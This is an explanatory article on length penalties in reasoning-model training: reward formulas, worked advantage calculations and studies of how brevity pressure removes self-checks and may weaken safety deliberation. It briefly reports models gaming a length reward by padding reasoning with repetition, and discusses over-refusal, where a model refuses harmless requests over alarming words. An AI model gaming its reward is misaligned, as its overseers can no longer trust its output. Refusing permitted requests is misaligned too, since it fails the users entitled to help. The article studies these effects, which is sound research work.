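# Length penalties in reasoning models and their effect on self-checking and safety reasoning

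## Reasoning models and the cost of long reasoning

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought or trace, before it gives an answer. When asked for 24 × 17, an ordinary language model starts its answer immediately, while a reasoning model first works through the multiplication in writing, sometimes at great length. OpenAI's o1 made the approach widely known in 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, which anyone can download, in January 2025.

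Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, a chain of thought can run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands, depending on how hard the problem is. OpenAI hides this text from customers but still bills them for it. A "reasoning effort" setting lets customers trade quality against speed and price.

### Where the checking comes from

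Developers train models to produce long chains of thought mainly through reinforcement learning. The model produces attempts, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For mathematics and code, the scoring program can be simple because it only has to compare a final answer with the known solution or run the code against tests.

The best-known published case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1. The paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes its training in detail. For each question, the model generated 16 rollouts, each a complete sampled response containing both reasoning and answer. A rollout earned reward for a correct final answer and for keeping to a set format, but not for the quality of its reasoning. To compare each rollout with its group, the training procedure subtracted the group's mean reward from the rollout's reward and divided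 the result by the group's standard deviation. Leaving format aside, suppose 4 of the 16 rollouts are right and score 1, while the other 12 score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right rollout gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then raises the probability of the text in the right rollouts and lowers the probability of the text in the wrong ones.

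The score applies to the whole rollout, regardless of which parts helped. If the model recomputes a product, finds a mistake and gets the right answer, training reinforces the recomputing along with everything else. Without a length penalty, a check that finds no mistakes doesn't lower the score.

R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a hard American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps, and its responses grew steadily longer. DeepSeek also counted ten reflective words, including "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found that their number grew to five to seven times what it was at the start. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek doubled the permitted response length at about step 8,200, which may account for some of that spike.

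These words tend to accompany self-verification and backtracking. Self-verification means testing a result the model has already reached, for example by recomputing it. Backtracking means abandoning or revising an earlier step, and *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that phrases opening with "wait" or "alternatively" often signal it. Under the definitions in *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), a model can verify without backtracking, because verification requires only that it check intermediate results, while backtracking requires it to find an error and explicitly revise its approach.

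An invented trace for the following problem shows both. A hall has 24 rows of 17 seats, and 39 seats are broken. How many seats can people use?

| Part of the trace | Text |
|---|---|
| Solution steps | 24 × 10 = 240 and 24 × 7 = 158, so the hall has 398 seats. Now take away the broken ones. |
| First answer | 398 − 39 = 359. |
| Check (self-verification) | Wait, let me redo 24 × 7. 20 × 7 = 140 and 4 × 7 = 28, which makes 168. |
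| Correction (backtracking) | So the hall has 408 seats, and 408 − 39 = 369. |
| Final answer | 369 |

If the model had multiplied correctly the first time, the check would have looked much the same but would not have changed the answer. The length of a check therefore does not indicate whether it corrected an error.

Later evidence suggests that reinforcement learning did not invent these habits, although DeepSeek's account of an "aha moment" in training can give that impression. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) tested DeepSeek's base model on 500 mathematics problems and found that it already wrote "wait" and "verify the problem" before any reinforcement learning. DeepSeek acknowledges that the base model's training text included a large volume of reasoning traces.

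*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) is the widest search for the origin of the word "wait" in model reasoning. In 18 reinforcement learning runs that began from base models without the "wait" habit, accuracy on a standard mathematics test rose by a median of 42.9 points, but the word stayed nearly absent in 17 of the runs. When developers fine-tuned 14 such models on written reasoning traces, 13 began using it. Reinforcement learning could make the word more common in models that already used it. In one version of the open model OLMo-3, the rate rose from about 5 to nearly 13 per thousand tokens. In one of the researchers' own experiments, however, reinforcement learning removed a "wait" habit that the model had learned from fine-tuning.

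The habit of self-checking usually comes from training text, and the reward then strengthens or weakens it. Nobody wrote these checks into the model by hand or designed a reward for them. Kou and colleagues also point out that models can improve a great deal without ever writing "wait", which is a reason for caution about evidence based on counting words. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* found that more self-reflection in R1-Zero did not necessarily mean higher accuracy.

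### Why developers want shorter reasoning

Long reasoning costs money. Anthropic charges $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2 (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). At that price, a response of 10,000 tokens costs 40 cents and one of 500 tokens costs 2 cents. For a service that handles a million requests a day, the longer responses would cost $380,000 more per day.

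Long reasoning also takes time, because a model produces its tokens one after another. At an assumed speed of 100 tokens per second, the longer response takes 100 seconds and the shorter one 5. Most research on the subject reports tokens rather than seconds, because seconds depend heavily on hardware and software, as Zhu and Li (2025) explain in their survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*. In *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, Arora and Zanette (2025) point out that the computation required for attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to the earlier ones, grows with the square of the length. They add that a provider whose models reason at length may have to run at a loss to match a competitor's offer, and that shorter reasoning cuts carbon emissions.

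OpenAI's customers pay for a model's reasoning even if the response reaches its token limit before any visible answer appears, so the company advises new users to reserve at least 25,000 tokens. Brevity has also become a selling point. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promises better results on demanding tasks "with fewer output tokens".

Many reasoning tokens go to overthinking, which is reasoning that continues after it has stopped improving the answer. The classic example comes from *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024). The test model, QwQ-32B-Preview, answered the question in the title with 13 successive solutions, including conversions to binary and Roman numerals. It used 901 tokens, though it had reached the right answer after 39.

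In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) studied harder problems. They cut each finished reasoning trace off at many points and had the model answer 16 times from every cut, which gave a curve of accuracy against length for each trace. Across six models and four groups of problems in mathematics, science and programming, 64.3% of the reasoning tokens came after accuracy had first reached its peak. Accuracy at the end of the full trace was 9.03 percentage points below that peak.

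The second figure needs careful interpretation because the researchers located each trace's peak in hindsight, and the maximum of noisy estimates tends to overstate the true peak. A real stopping rule could not reliably find it. The average also combines very different results across subjects. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, 78.8% of the tokens came after the peak but accuracy fell by only 1.83 points, so most overthinking in mathematics wastes tokens and does little damage. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, a smaller share of tokens came after the peak (61.4%), but accuracy fell by 16.98 points.

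Much of this surplus text is checking. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (Min, Vaccarino and colleagues, 2026) found that five models wrote 41–52% of their reasoning tokens after first reaching their final answer, often verifying or rephrasing what they had already established. But an answer that looks settled may still change. When Min and colleagues used an existing method to stop Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking as soon as consecutive trial answers agreed, its accuracy across five benchmarks fell from 81.7% to 23.2%. Useful checks are mixed in with useless ones, so any method for shortening the reasoning has to find a way to keep the useful checks.

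One way to shorten reasoning is to add a length penalty during training, a term that lowers the reward for longer responses. *Think Dense, Not Long* (Peng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) argues that reinforcement learning with checked answers often encourages verbosity, and that a naive penalty can severely hurt accuracy.

### Reasoning about safety

Some reasoning models also use the chain of thought to decide whether to answer at all. Safety deliberation is reasoning, before the answer, about whether a request is harmful and which rule applies. Policy recall is the part of that reasoning in which the model states or applies a rule from its training. Some developers use written rules to train models to reason this way, a method known as deliberative alignment.

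Take another invented case, in which a user asks how phone-tracking apps stay hidden.

| Part of the trace | Text |
|---|---|
| Reading the request | Someone who fears that a partner is tracking them might ask this. So might someone who wants to track a partner. |
| Rule recalled | The surveillance rule allows help with finding trackers. It forbids help with following a person in secret. |
| Decision | Explain how to find and remove such an app. Leave out how to install or conceal one. |

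A model that skipped these steps would have to judge the question by its wording. It might refuse because of the words "tracking" and "hidden", which would fail a frightened user, or it might answer in full and help a stalker.

A checker for mathematics answers cannot judge safety, so developers need another signal. For R1, *DeepSeek-R1* describes a separate safety reward. DeepSeek trained a scoring model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe, and this scorer judged the whole response, including the reasoning. The labels do not directly reward recalling a rule. Under such a scheme, safety deliberation persists if it helps the score, much like checking in mathematics.

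More reasoning is not always safer. DeepSeek warns that if a user tricks R1 past its safeguards, the model's strong reasoning can make the dangerous plans it produces more workable. Shorter reasoning could in principle reduce that harm, while also weakening the model's judgement about whether to help.

Researchers usually measure the outcome with two rates. The harmful compliance rate, also called the attack success rate, is the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. Either rate alone can mislead. For example, a model that refuses every request has a harmful compliance rate of 0% but is useless.

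Less extreme cases are harder to spot. For example, a model might fulfil 20 of 200 harmful requests (10%) and refuse 10 of 200 harmless ones (5%). After training for brevity, it might fulfil only 8 of the harmful requests (4%) but refuse 50 of the harmless ones (25%). The model may have stopped weighing requests and started refusing any that contain an alarming word, but a study that reported only harmful compliance would show an improvement.

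Training for brevity could well affect self-checking and safety deliberation differently. In mathematics, a model that drops a check it needed gets the answer wrong and loses reward, which discourages dropping such checks to some extent. If a developer trains for brevity on mathematics alone, the training never scores replies to risky requests, so the reward does nothing to preserve the safety reasoning that would have preceded them.

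## How a length penalty works in training

A length penalty changes only the scoring in the reinforcement learning loop, so the shorter of two correct answers gets a higher score.

*How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) proves that rewarding success alone leads to overthinking in a simplified model of reasoning, where a trace succeeds once it contains enough useful steps. Pressure to be brief therefore has to come from something other than the correctness score. Some of it comes from the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can handle, because a rollout that exceeds the limit doesn't produce an answer.

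Responses can also get shorter in training without a penalty, which the proof does not rule out. This happened on competition problems when Arora and Zanette trained two models with the penalty switched off. They suspect the reason is that the models had only imitated R1's long traces and had never been through reinforcement learning themselves, or that the training problems were too easy.

### One training step

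Arora and Zanette worked with two small open models that DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning on R1's output, and with 3,200 mathematics problems that have numerical answers. Each training step drew 32 problems, and the model wrote 8 rollouts for each. The reward for a rollout was

R = correct × (1 − α·σ(z))

Here "correct" is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. To get z, the program subtracts the mean length of the correct rollouts for that problem from the rollout's length, then divides by the standard deviation of those correct rollouts' lengths. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), maps z to a value between 0 and 1. The constant α sets the penalty's strength and is below 1, so even a very long right answer scores more than a wrong one. Wrong answers score 0 at any length, which makes this a correct-only penalty.

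Standardising the length penalises a rollout for being long compared with the model's other right answers to the same problem. A simpler formula, which Peng and colleagues present as the standard one, gives a right answer a reward of 1 − γ × length, where γ is a small constant. Under that formula, a right answer to a hard problem that needs 9,000 tokens loses far more reward than a right answer to an easy problem that needs 500, however efficiently the model solves the hard one.

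Suppose α is 0.4 and three correct rollouts have 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens. Their mean length is 2,000 and their standard deviation is about 816, so their z values are about −1.22, 0 and +1.22. Their rewards are about 0.91, 0.80 and 0.69.

Arora and Zanette then calculate each rollout's advantage, which is its reward minus the mean reward of the other rollouts for the same problem. Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and the effect grows with the size of the advantage. A cap limits how much one update can change the probability of any token.

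| Rollout | Reward | Advantage if all three are right | Advantage if a fourth rollout is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 1,000 tokens | 0.91 | +0.16 | +0.41 |
| Right, 2,000 tokens | 0.80 | 0.00 | +0.27 |
| Right, 3,000 tokens | 0.69 | −0.16 | +0.12 |
| Wrong, any length | 0 | (absent) | −0.80 |

When all three rollouts are correct, training discourages the longest. Adding one failed attempt at the same problem reverses this, because the longest rollout's reward is unchanged but now exceeds the average of the others. The shorter correct answers are still reinforced more, so the model shifts towards shorter answers in both cases, but it learns to avoid the long solution only when every rollout is correct.

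### Easy problems carry most of the pressure

The penalty's effect on long answers therefore depends on how often the model solves the problem. If the other correct answers earn an average reward of 0.80, a long one that earns 0.69 becomes less likely only when more than about 86% of the other rollouts are correct (0.69 ÷ 0.80). With α at 0.05, the threshold rises to nearly 99%, so in a group of eight, all seven others must be correct. On a problem the model always solves, rewards differ only by length, and a check that found no error only makes the answer longer.

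The results are consistent with this arithmetic. With α at 0.2, the larger model used 77% fewer tokens on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, than the same model trained without a penalty. On AIME 2024, it used only 22% fewer. Answers to easy problems also contain more unnecessary text to cut, so the comparison within groups may not fully explain the difference.

Peng and colleagues argue that mixing correctness and length in one comparison is a main reason why simple penalties often reduce accuracy, since the wrong answers in a group shift the average used to judge the length of the right ones.

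Dividing each advantage by the group's standard deviation, as R1's training procedure, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), does, can also make the penalty much harsher than its designer intended. In the example where every answer is right, the division turns the advantages into +1.22, 0 and −1.22. With α at 0.05, the rewards are much closer together, but the standard deviation shrinks in proportion, so the advantages stay the same and α no longer controls the strength of the penalty.

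Arora and Zanette consider rewards spread evenly between 1 − α and 1. They show that subtracting the mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the shortest answer an advantage of √3, or about 1.73, whatever the value of α. They left this division out of their method. When they restored it as a test, response length fell quickly and accuracy also fell.

Without the division, α controlled how much the responses shortened. At 0.1, the larger model's responses on MATH-500 fell from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800, and its accuracy dropped by about one percentage point. At 0.4 the loss was larger, and Arora and Zanette think responses shrank too fast for the model to adapt. They also prove that the best possible model under their reward would still solve every problem, assuming the model can learn any mix of responses and can find at least one right answer to each problem. The proof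 describes where training would end under these ideal conditions, but a real model can lose accuracy on the way, as happened at 0.4.

### Targets and cut-offs

α cannot set a particular length. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, put the desired length in the prompt instead. Their method, length-controlled policy optimisation, adds an instruction such as "Think for 2,000 tokens" to each training problem, with the number drawn at random between 100 and 4,000. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus 0.0003 for each token by which the response misses the target in either direction.

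Missing the requested length by 1,000 tokens therefore lowers the score by 0.3, whether the answer is right or wrong. The penalty also applies to answers that are too short. If the prompt asks for 3,900 tokens and the model solves the problem in 300, it scores −0.08, which is less than a wrong answer of exactly the requested length would score.

After 700 steps of this training, the resulting model, L1-Exact, missed its target lengths by about 3% on average on mathematics problems and by 20–40% on other subjects. Aggarwal and Welleck then trained it for another 120 steps under a second rule, in which the target length is a maximum. Wrong answers get no reward. A right answer gets 0.5 if it is exactly the target length, more if it is shorter, and less, down to zero, if it is longer.

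When held to short responses, the resulting model, L1-Max, did better than L1-Exact. It solved 46.2% of problems across four mathematics tests with responses averaging 720 tokens, while L1-Exact solved 41.2% with 758. The gap is consistent with an exact target making a model use more tokens than it needs on easy problems. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), on a recommendation model that proposes search queries, warns of a related problem, that a model rewarded for approaching a set length can fill the space with repetition.

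A hard cut-off is simpler still. *ThinkPrune* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) discarded everything beyond a token limit before scoring. A response that did not reach its answer within the limit got zero, even if the discarded part contained the correct answer. *ThinkPrune* trained the model on 2,470 competition problems, stated the limit in its instructions, and lowered the limit in stages from 4,000 tokens to 3,000 and then 2,000.

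| Starting model | Earlier reinforcement learning | Average tokens | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | No | 10,355 → 3,574 | 56.8% → 57.4% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | Yes | 5,914 → 3,370 | 65.7% → 63.2% |
| QwQ-32B | Yes | 8,763 → 4,494 | 85.6% → 82.4% |

Every model lost accuracy except the one with no earlier reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning usually improves such a model, so the gain from training on problems may have hidden a loss from the length limit. The two models that had already been trained this way lost 2.5 and 3.2 points. Part of the loss was also deliberate, because Hou and colleagues kept the shortest version of each model whose accuracy on older AIME problems had fallen by no more than a tenth.

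The limit applied only during training, and the models did not always stay within it afterwards. On AIME 2024, the smallest model averaged 5,631 tokens after training with a 2,000-token limit.

The rules differ most in how they treat a long correct answer to a problem the model sometimes gets wrong. The table below applies five of them to the same four rollouts and assumes that α for L1-Max is 0.0003, as in L1-Exact. The last row shows a plain penalty of 0.3 × length ÷ 6,000 on every answer.

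| Rule | Right, 1,000 | Right, 2,000 | Right, 3,000 | Wrong, 4,000 | Advantage of the 3,000-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and Zanette, α = 0.4 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0 | +0.12 |
| L1-Exact, target 2,000 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.70 | −0.60 | +0.33 |
| L1-Max, budget 2,000 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 | −0.23 |
| Cut-off at 2,500 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.67 |
| Penalty on every answer | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | −0.20 | +0.30 |

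Each advantage in the last column is again the answer's reward minus the mean of the other three rewards. A cut-off does not penalize length below the limit, but a correct answer just above it gets the same reward as a wrong one, whether the problem is easy or hard.

### Penalties on wrong answers

Wrong answers are often the longest. In *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that wrong answers were longer than right ones in every group of models they compared on MATH-500. One failed response contained the word "wait" 577 times. A length penalty that applies only to correct answers does not directly discourage such text, so penalizing every answer for its length looks like an easy way to reduce it.

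In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, for 1,200 steps using GRPO with groups of 16 rollouts. They kept the bonus for short right answers fixed and set the weight of the length term for wrong answers to 0, 0.01, 0.05 or 0.10.

Every run with a weight above zero collapsed, meaning length and accuracy fell together and stayed low. At a weight of 0.01, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 88.8% to 65.8%, and the average response fell from 5,553 tokens to 901. One of two runs with a weight of zero also collapsed, to 59.6% accuracy and 591 tokens, while the other finished at 84.4% and 2,255 tokens.

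Lee and colleagues begin their explanation with problems on which every rollout fails. If the penalty applies only to correct answers, all of these rollouts score zero and the group provides no training signal. If wrong answers also lose reward for length, the shortest one scores highest. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so even a tiny difference in reward produces a full-sized advantage. For example, if two wrong rollouts have 3,000 and 3,010 tokens, the shorter gets an advantage of +1 and the longer gets −1, exactly as they would if the lengths were 300 and 3,000.

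The weight cancels out in an all-wrong group, just as α does in an all-right group, which is why a weight of 0.01 can do so much damage. Training on problems it cannot yet solve makes the model give up sooner. If that makes it less accurate, all-wrong groups become more common and the push toward shorter answers grows stronger. Groups with both right and wrong answers add a smaller, steadier push in the same direction.

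A similar process can occur among correct answers, and Lee and colleagues attribute the collapse of the correct-only run to it. Their remedy adjusts the penalty during training, like the adaptive designs discussed later.

The experiment is only suggestive, because it used one small model, with one run for each weight above zero and two at zero, one of which also failed. The paper's explanation for the collapses also depends on long wrong answers losing the most reward, but the formula printed for these runs takes the most from short wrong answers. The explanation could still be right if the formula is a misprint, but if the runs used the formula as printed, something else made them collapse.

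L1-Exact applies its length penalty to wrong answers too, yet it trained successfully for 700 steps, so collapse is not inevitable. Its length targets probably prevented collapse, because a response that is too short also loses reward. By contrast, *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* describes a decline much like Lee and colleagues' under a fixed penalty. The model first began answering directly with little visible reasoning, and continued pressure then removed the reasoning faster than the model could keep its queries tied to the user's input.

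*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reward by Yeo and colleagues that favours short reasoning when the answer is right and longer reasoning when it is wrong, on the theory that a failed attempt needed more work. On hard questions, the model increased its reward by padding its reasoning with repetition, which *A Survey of Efficient Reasoning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports as "length hacking".

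When training rewards brevity regardless of correctness, the model can learn to write very short, unhelpful responses. This happened in a small experiment in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, which added a reward term for any response under a token budget.

### Is the penalty to blame for lost accuracy?

In *DLER*, a paper from the chip maker NVIDIA, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers have put too much effort into designing clever penalties. They used a hard cut-off at 4,000 tokens. They attributed the usual loss of accuracy to poor optimisation, the step in which training turns scores into changes in the model, and made three changes to the training.

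The first was the division by each group's standard deviation. Cutting responses off makes rewards noisier, and the variance of the advantages rose from 0.29 with a limit of 16,000 tokens to 0.40 with a limit of 4,000. Liu and colleagues therefore divided by the standard deviation of the whole batch of 512 problems. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept falling with ordinary GRPO, but with the batch-wide standard deviation it began to recover after about 100 steps and ended up around three points higher at about the same length.

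They also loosened the cap on how far an update can raise a token's probability. The cap affected only about 1% of tokens, but many of these were reflective words such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively". A token that hits the cap contributes nothing to the update, so a successful rollout could not make these words more likely.

In their last change, Liu and colleagues threw out problems whose rollouts all got the same score and drew new ones until the batch was full. Early in training, all 16 rollouts scored zero on nearly half the problems, mostly because they all ran past the length limit. Later, all 16 scored one on nearly 40% of problems. Without this change, the model's responses settled at about 2,000 tokens, half the limit. With it, they shortened at first and then grew again to use the available length.

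The full recipe cut the average response of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B from 7,747 tokens to 2,405 across five mathematics benchmarks, and accuracy rose slightly on all five. On AIME 2024, for example, accuracy went from 55.4% to 55.6%.

This is good evidence that the optimiser matters, because the same cut-off gave different accuracy under different training procedures. It is weaker evidence that shortening the reasoning doesn't reduce accuracy. The starting model had only been trained to imitate R1, so gains from reinforcement learning on 40,000 problems could have hidden a loss from the cut-off, as they could have in *ThinkPrune*. Comparing the finished model with one trained the same way but without the cut-off could separate the two effects, which a comparison with the original model cannot do.

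Liu and colleagues found a similar result with a stronger model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B. Its responses shrank from 5,996 tokens to 2,735, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 66.4% to 63.5%, although three of the other four benchmarks improved slightly. They blame the drop on the public training problems, which they consider too easy for such a model. When they applied only the largest changes from training to the original model, at reduced strength, it regained the lost accuracy, but responses grew to 3,237 tokens.

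They also combined their recipe with several other penalties, including the L1-Max reward. Each gave a different balance of length and accuracy, and none was clearly better than the plain cut-off. So better optimisation can recover much of the accuracy lost in earlier work, but the designer still has to choose between shorter responses and more accurate ones.

### What developers say they do

Length penalties are also used outside research experiments. The *Survey of Efficient Reasoning* reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI added a length reward when training Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from early 2025, after noticing that its responses were rapidly getting longer. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a method called Toggle, which the company used to train a later model. Toggle alternates between phases with a token budget that depends on the task and phases in which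 the model may write up to the maximum length. Output fell by 25–30% with little effect on performance.

The Korean company Naver took its method from the academic literature. According to the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), Naver trained the model for about 300 steps with the L1-Exact reward, to teach it to follow a stated length, and then for about 100 steps with L1-Max, to shorten its reasoning where possible. Each prompt specified one of five budgets between 1,024 and 16,384 tokens.

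*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) gives less detail about the form of its length penalty. It lists the penalty among the rewards for reasoning and agent tasks (those in which the model uses tools over many steps) but doesn't specify whether it applies to wrong answers. DeepSeek calculates a rollout's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the rollout's reward. It no longer divides the result by the standard deviation, a step that Arora and Zanette found very damaging when combined with a length penalty. DeepSeek also trained an experimental version, V3.2-Speciale, with a reduced penalty to see what longer reasoning could achieve.

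DeepSeek trained V3.2 on reasoning, agent tasks and alignment with human preferences in a single stage, but it lists the length penalty only for reasoning and agent tasks. For general tasks, it lists a model that scores responses against written criteria. The report does not specify whether requests that call for a safety judgement count as general tasks. If they do, the penalty does not apply to them directly, and any shortening of the model's safety reasoning would have to carry over from training on reasoning and agent tasks.

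*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes three reasoning modes, from one that answers without a chain of thought to one for the hardest problems. During reinforcement learning, DeepSeek gave each mode its own length penalty and context window. It then trained a single final model to imitate more than ten specialist models, so the final model learned much about how long to reason from those models.

The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (JetBrains, 2026) describes a penalty on particular words instead of length. JetBrains used it on a model that was meant to answer directly but kept deliberating visibly. A program counted words and phrases such as "wait", "actually" and "let me think" in each correct rollout and reduced the reward in three tiers as the count rose. Near the end of training, the average mathematics rollout contained 0.6 such words, compared with 7.3 in a run without the penalty. JetBrains exempted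 mathematics and reasoning tasks in the model's thinking mode, where it regarded those words as legitimate output.

Training can also favour short answers by accident. DeepSeek's computing cluster sometimes interrupts a rollout to make room for a more urgent job. If interrupted rollouts restarted from the beginning, short responses would be over-represented among the completed ones because they are more likely to finish before the next interruption, and the model would learn to write less. *DeepSeek-V4* explains that the company therefore saves every token as the model produces it and resumes from the point of interruption.

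## Why checking steps are cut, and by how much

Under a correct-only penalty, a check that finds nothing wrong lowers the reward, and only a check that turns a wrong answer into a right one raises it. The model can't tell in advance which will happen, so the effect of training on checking depends on how often checks fix an error and how much length they add.

### When a check pays for itself

Take again the example with α at 0.4, where a right answer of 1,000 tokens earns 0.91, a right answer of 3,000 tokens earns 0.69, and a wrong answer earns nothing. Suppose the extra 2,000 tokens are a check. Call the model's accuracy p without the check and q with it. The average reward is 0.91p without the check and 0.69q with it, so the check pays only if

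q > (0.91 ÷ 0.69) × p ≈ 1.32 × p

A model that is right 60% of the time without the check therefore needs to be right about 79% of the time with it to earn the same average reward. Once accuracy without the check passes about 76% (0.69 ÷ 0.91), a check of that length lowers the average reward even if it raises accuracy to 100%.

| Accuracy without the check | Accuracy needed with the check | Share of errors the check must repair |
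|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40% | 14% |
| 50% | 66% | 32% |
| 60% | 79% | 48% |
| 70% | 92% | 74% |
| 90% | 119% (impossible) | more than all of them |

The last column assumes that the check never turns a right answer into a wrong one. If it sometimes does, it has to fix more errors to break even.

If a model already answers 90% of problems correctly, a check that caught every error would raise its accuracy to 100% but lower its average reward from 0.82 to 0.69. The penalty therefore removes checks on problems the model usually gets right, even if those checks would catch the rare errors.

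With a shorter check or a weaker penalty, checking can raise expected reward at higher first-try accuracies. If a check adds 1,000 tokens instead of 2,000, the reward for a correct answer is 0.80, and checking can raise expected reward up to a first-try accuracy of about 88%. With α at 0.05, correct short and long answers earn 0.99 and 0.96, and the 2,000-token check can raise expected reward up to about 97%. At that penalty, a model that is right 60% of the time on its first try benefits from the check if its accuracy rises to just 62%.

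These figures hold the normalisation fixed, so they treat 0.91 and 0.69 as fixed rewards for the two lengths. In training the rewards change, because each right answer is scored relative to the other right answers to the same problem. If all of them include the check, their average reward is about 0.80, and it is roughly the same if none do. Dropping the check therefore doesn't raise the group's average reward, but a single rollout that skips it scores higher than the others.

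The pressure to cut checks also doesn't weaken as checks become rare. Suppose that all eight rollouts are right, only one includes a check, and the answers are otherwise equally long. The rollout with the check earns 0.63 and the others earn 0.84. These rewards would be the same whether the check took 50 tokens or 2,000, because standardising rescales the differences in length. Real answers also vary in length for other reasons, which reduces the effect, but a short check can still incur a large penalty.

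In Arora and Zanette's idealised proof, the best model under their reward does no checking. It solves every problem, and its answers are on average no longer than any right answer available to it. Deleting a check from a right answer leaves a shorter right answer, so the model's answers contain no checks. This is harmless in the proof because the ideal model never makes mistakes. A real model does make mistakes, but it still gets a higher reward for leaving out the check whenever its first attempt is right.

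Easy problems also give training more short answers to reinforce. Before training their larger model, Arora and Zanette sampled eight of its answers to each problem. The shortest correct answer was on average 44% shorter than the mean on GSM8K, 32% shorter on MATH-500, and 26% shorter on AIME.

The paper's simplest example is the question "How much is 1+1?". Before training, the larger model wrote more than a page, confirming the answer with blocks, fingers and a number line, then with set theory, Python and the axioms of arithmetic. After training with α at 0.4, it identified the two numbers and added them, then needlessly repeated one of its sentences. The checks it dropped were unnecessary, but the reward doesn't distinguish them from checks on harder problems, which also lower the reward when they find no error.

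### Fewer backtracks, but also less text

In Arora and Zanette's experiments, the mean number of backtracks per MATH-500 answer fell from 19.14 to 6.39, a drop of 67%.

The two-thirds drop in backtracks is about what shorter answers alone would produce. At the strongest penalty, MATH-500 answers shrank by 59% in the larger model (from 4,086 tokens to 1,678) and by 74% in the smaller one (from 5,278 to 1,395), and the drop in backtracks falls between those two figures. The trained model backtracks much less per answer, but the count doesn't show that training cut backtracking more than it cut the rest of the reasoning.

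Some of the shortening didn't come from the penalty either, since responses got shorter even with it switched off. According to a later version of the paper, this happened because the training software averaged the training signal over the tokens in each response. Each token of a 1,000-token right answer was therefore reinforced three times as strongly as a token in an equally rewarded 3,000-token answer. For wrong answers, the same averaging weakened the training signal against long responses.

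When Arora and Zanette removed the averaging, the larger model's token use fell by an average of less than 1% across three mathematics tests, compared with 15% before. Responses still got 12% shorter on GSM8K, but they got 8% longer on AIME.

Comparing a trained model with the original can overstate the penalty's effect. In the smaller model, training without the penalty shortened MATH-500 answers from 5,278 tokens to 3,077, more than half of the total shortening at the strongest setting. Reflective words can also become rarer for reasons unrelated to length, such as the cap on updates that Liu and colleagues loosened.

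A rate per token addresses the first objection, because shorter answers alone don't lower it. In 2026, two researchers applied the same reward to Qwen3-4B, a small open model, using 2,400 of Arora and Zanette's training problems. They searched for a wide range of backtracking phrases, found "wait" was by far the most common, and used only that word as their measure.

The rate of "wait" per token fell during training with the penalty, so the penalty did more than shorten everything in proportion, at least on the training problems. To find out why, the researchers compared the longest and shortest correct answers to each problem. On average, the longest answer used "wait" more often per token, so a reward that favours the shortest answer also favours using the word less often. The gap was wider in the run with α at 0.4 than in the run without a penalty.

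The pattern was different on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, to which the researchers added a hint pointing to one of the options. Among responses that switched to the hinted option, the model trained with α at 0.4 used "wait" about as often per token as the model trained without a penalty. Among short responses of similar length, it used the word more often than either the model trained without a penalty or the original model.

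A rate can fall overall even while it rises among short answers, because the mix of short and long answers can also change. The following numbers are invented.

| | Before the penalty | After the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers (500 tokens each) | 5 answers, 1 "wait" each | 9 answers, 2 "waits" each |
| Long answers (2,000 tokens each) | 5 answers, 12 "waits" each | 1 answer, 12 "waits" |
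| Rate among short answers, per 1,000 tokens | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Rate overall, per 1,000 tokens | 5.2 | 4.6 |

A plausible reason for the higher rate among short answers is that they no longer come only from easy questions. Before training, a 500-token answer usually meant that the question needed little thought. After training, some 500-token answers are shortened versions of what used to take 2,000 tokens, and they keep some of the backtracking. If so, the penalty removes text around the checks as well as some of the checks.

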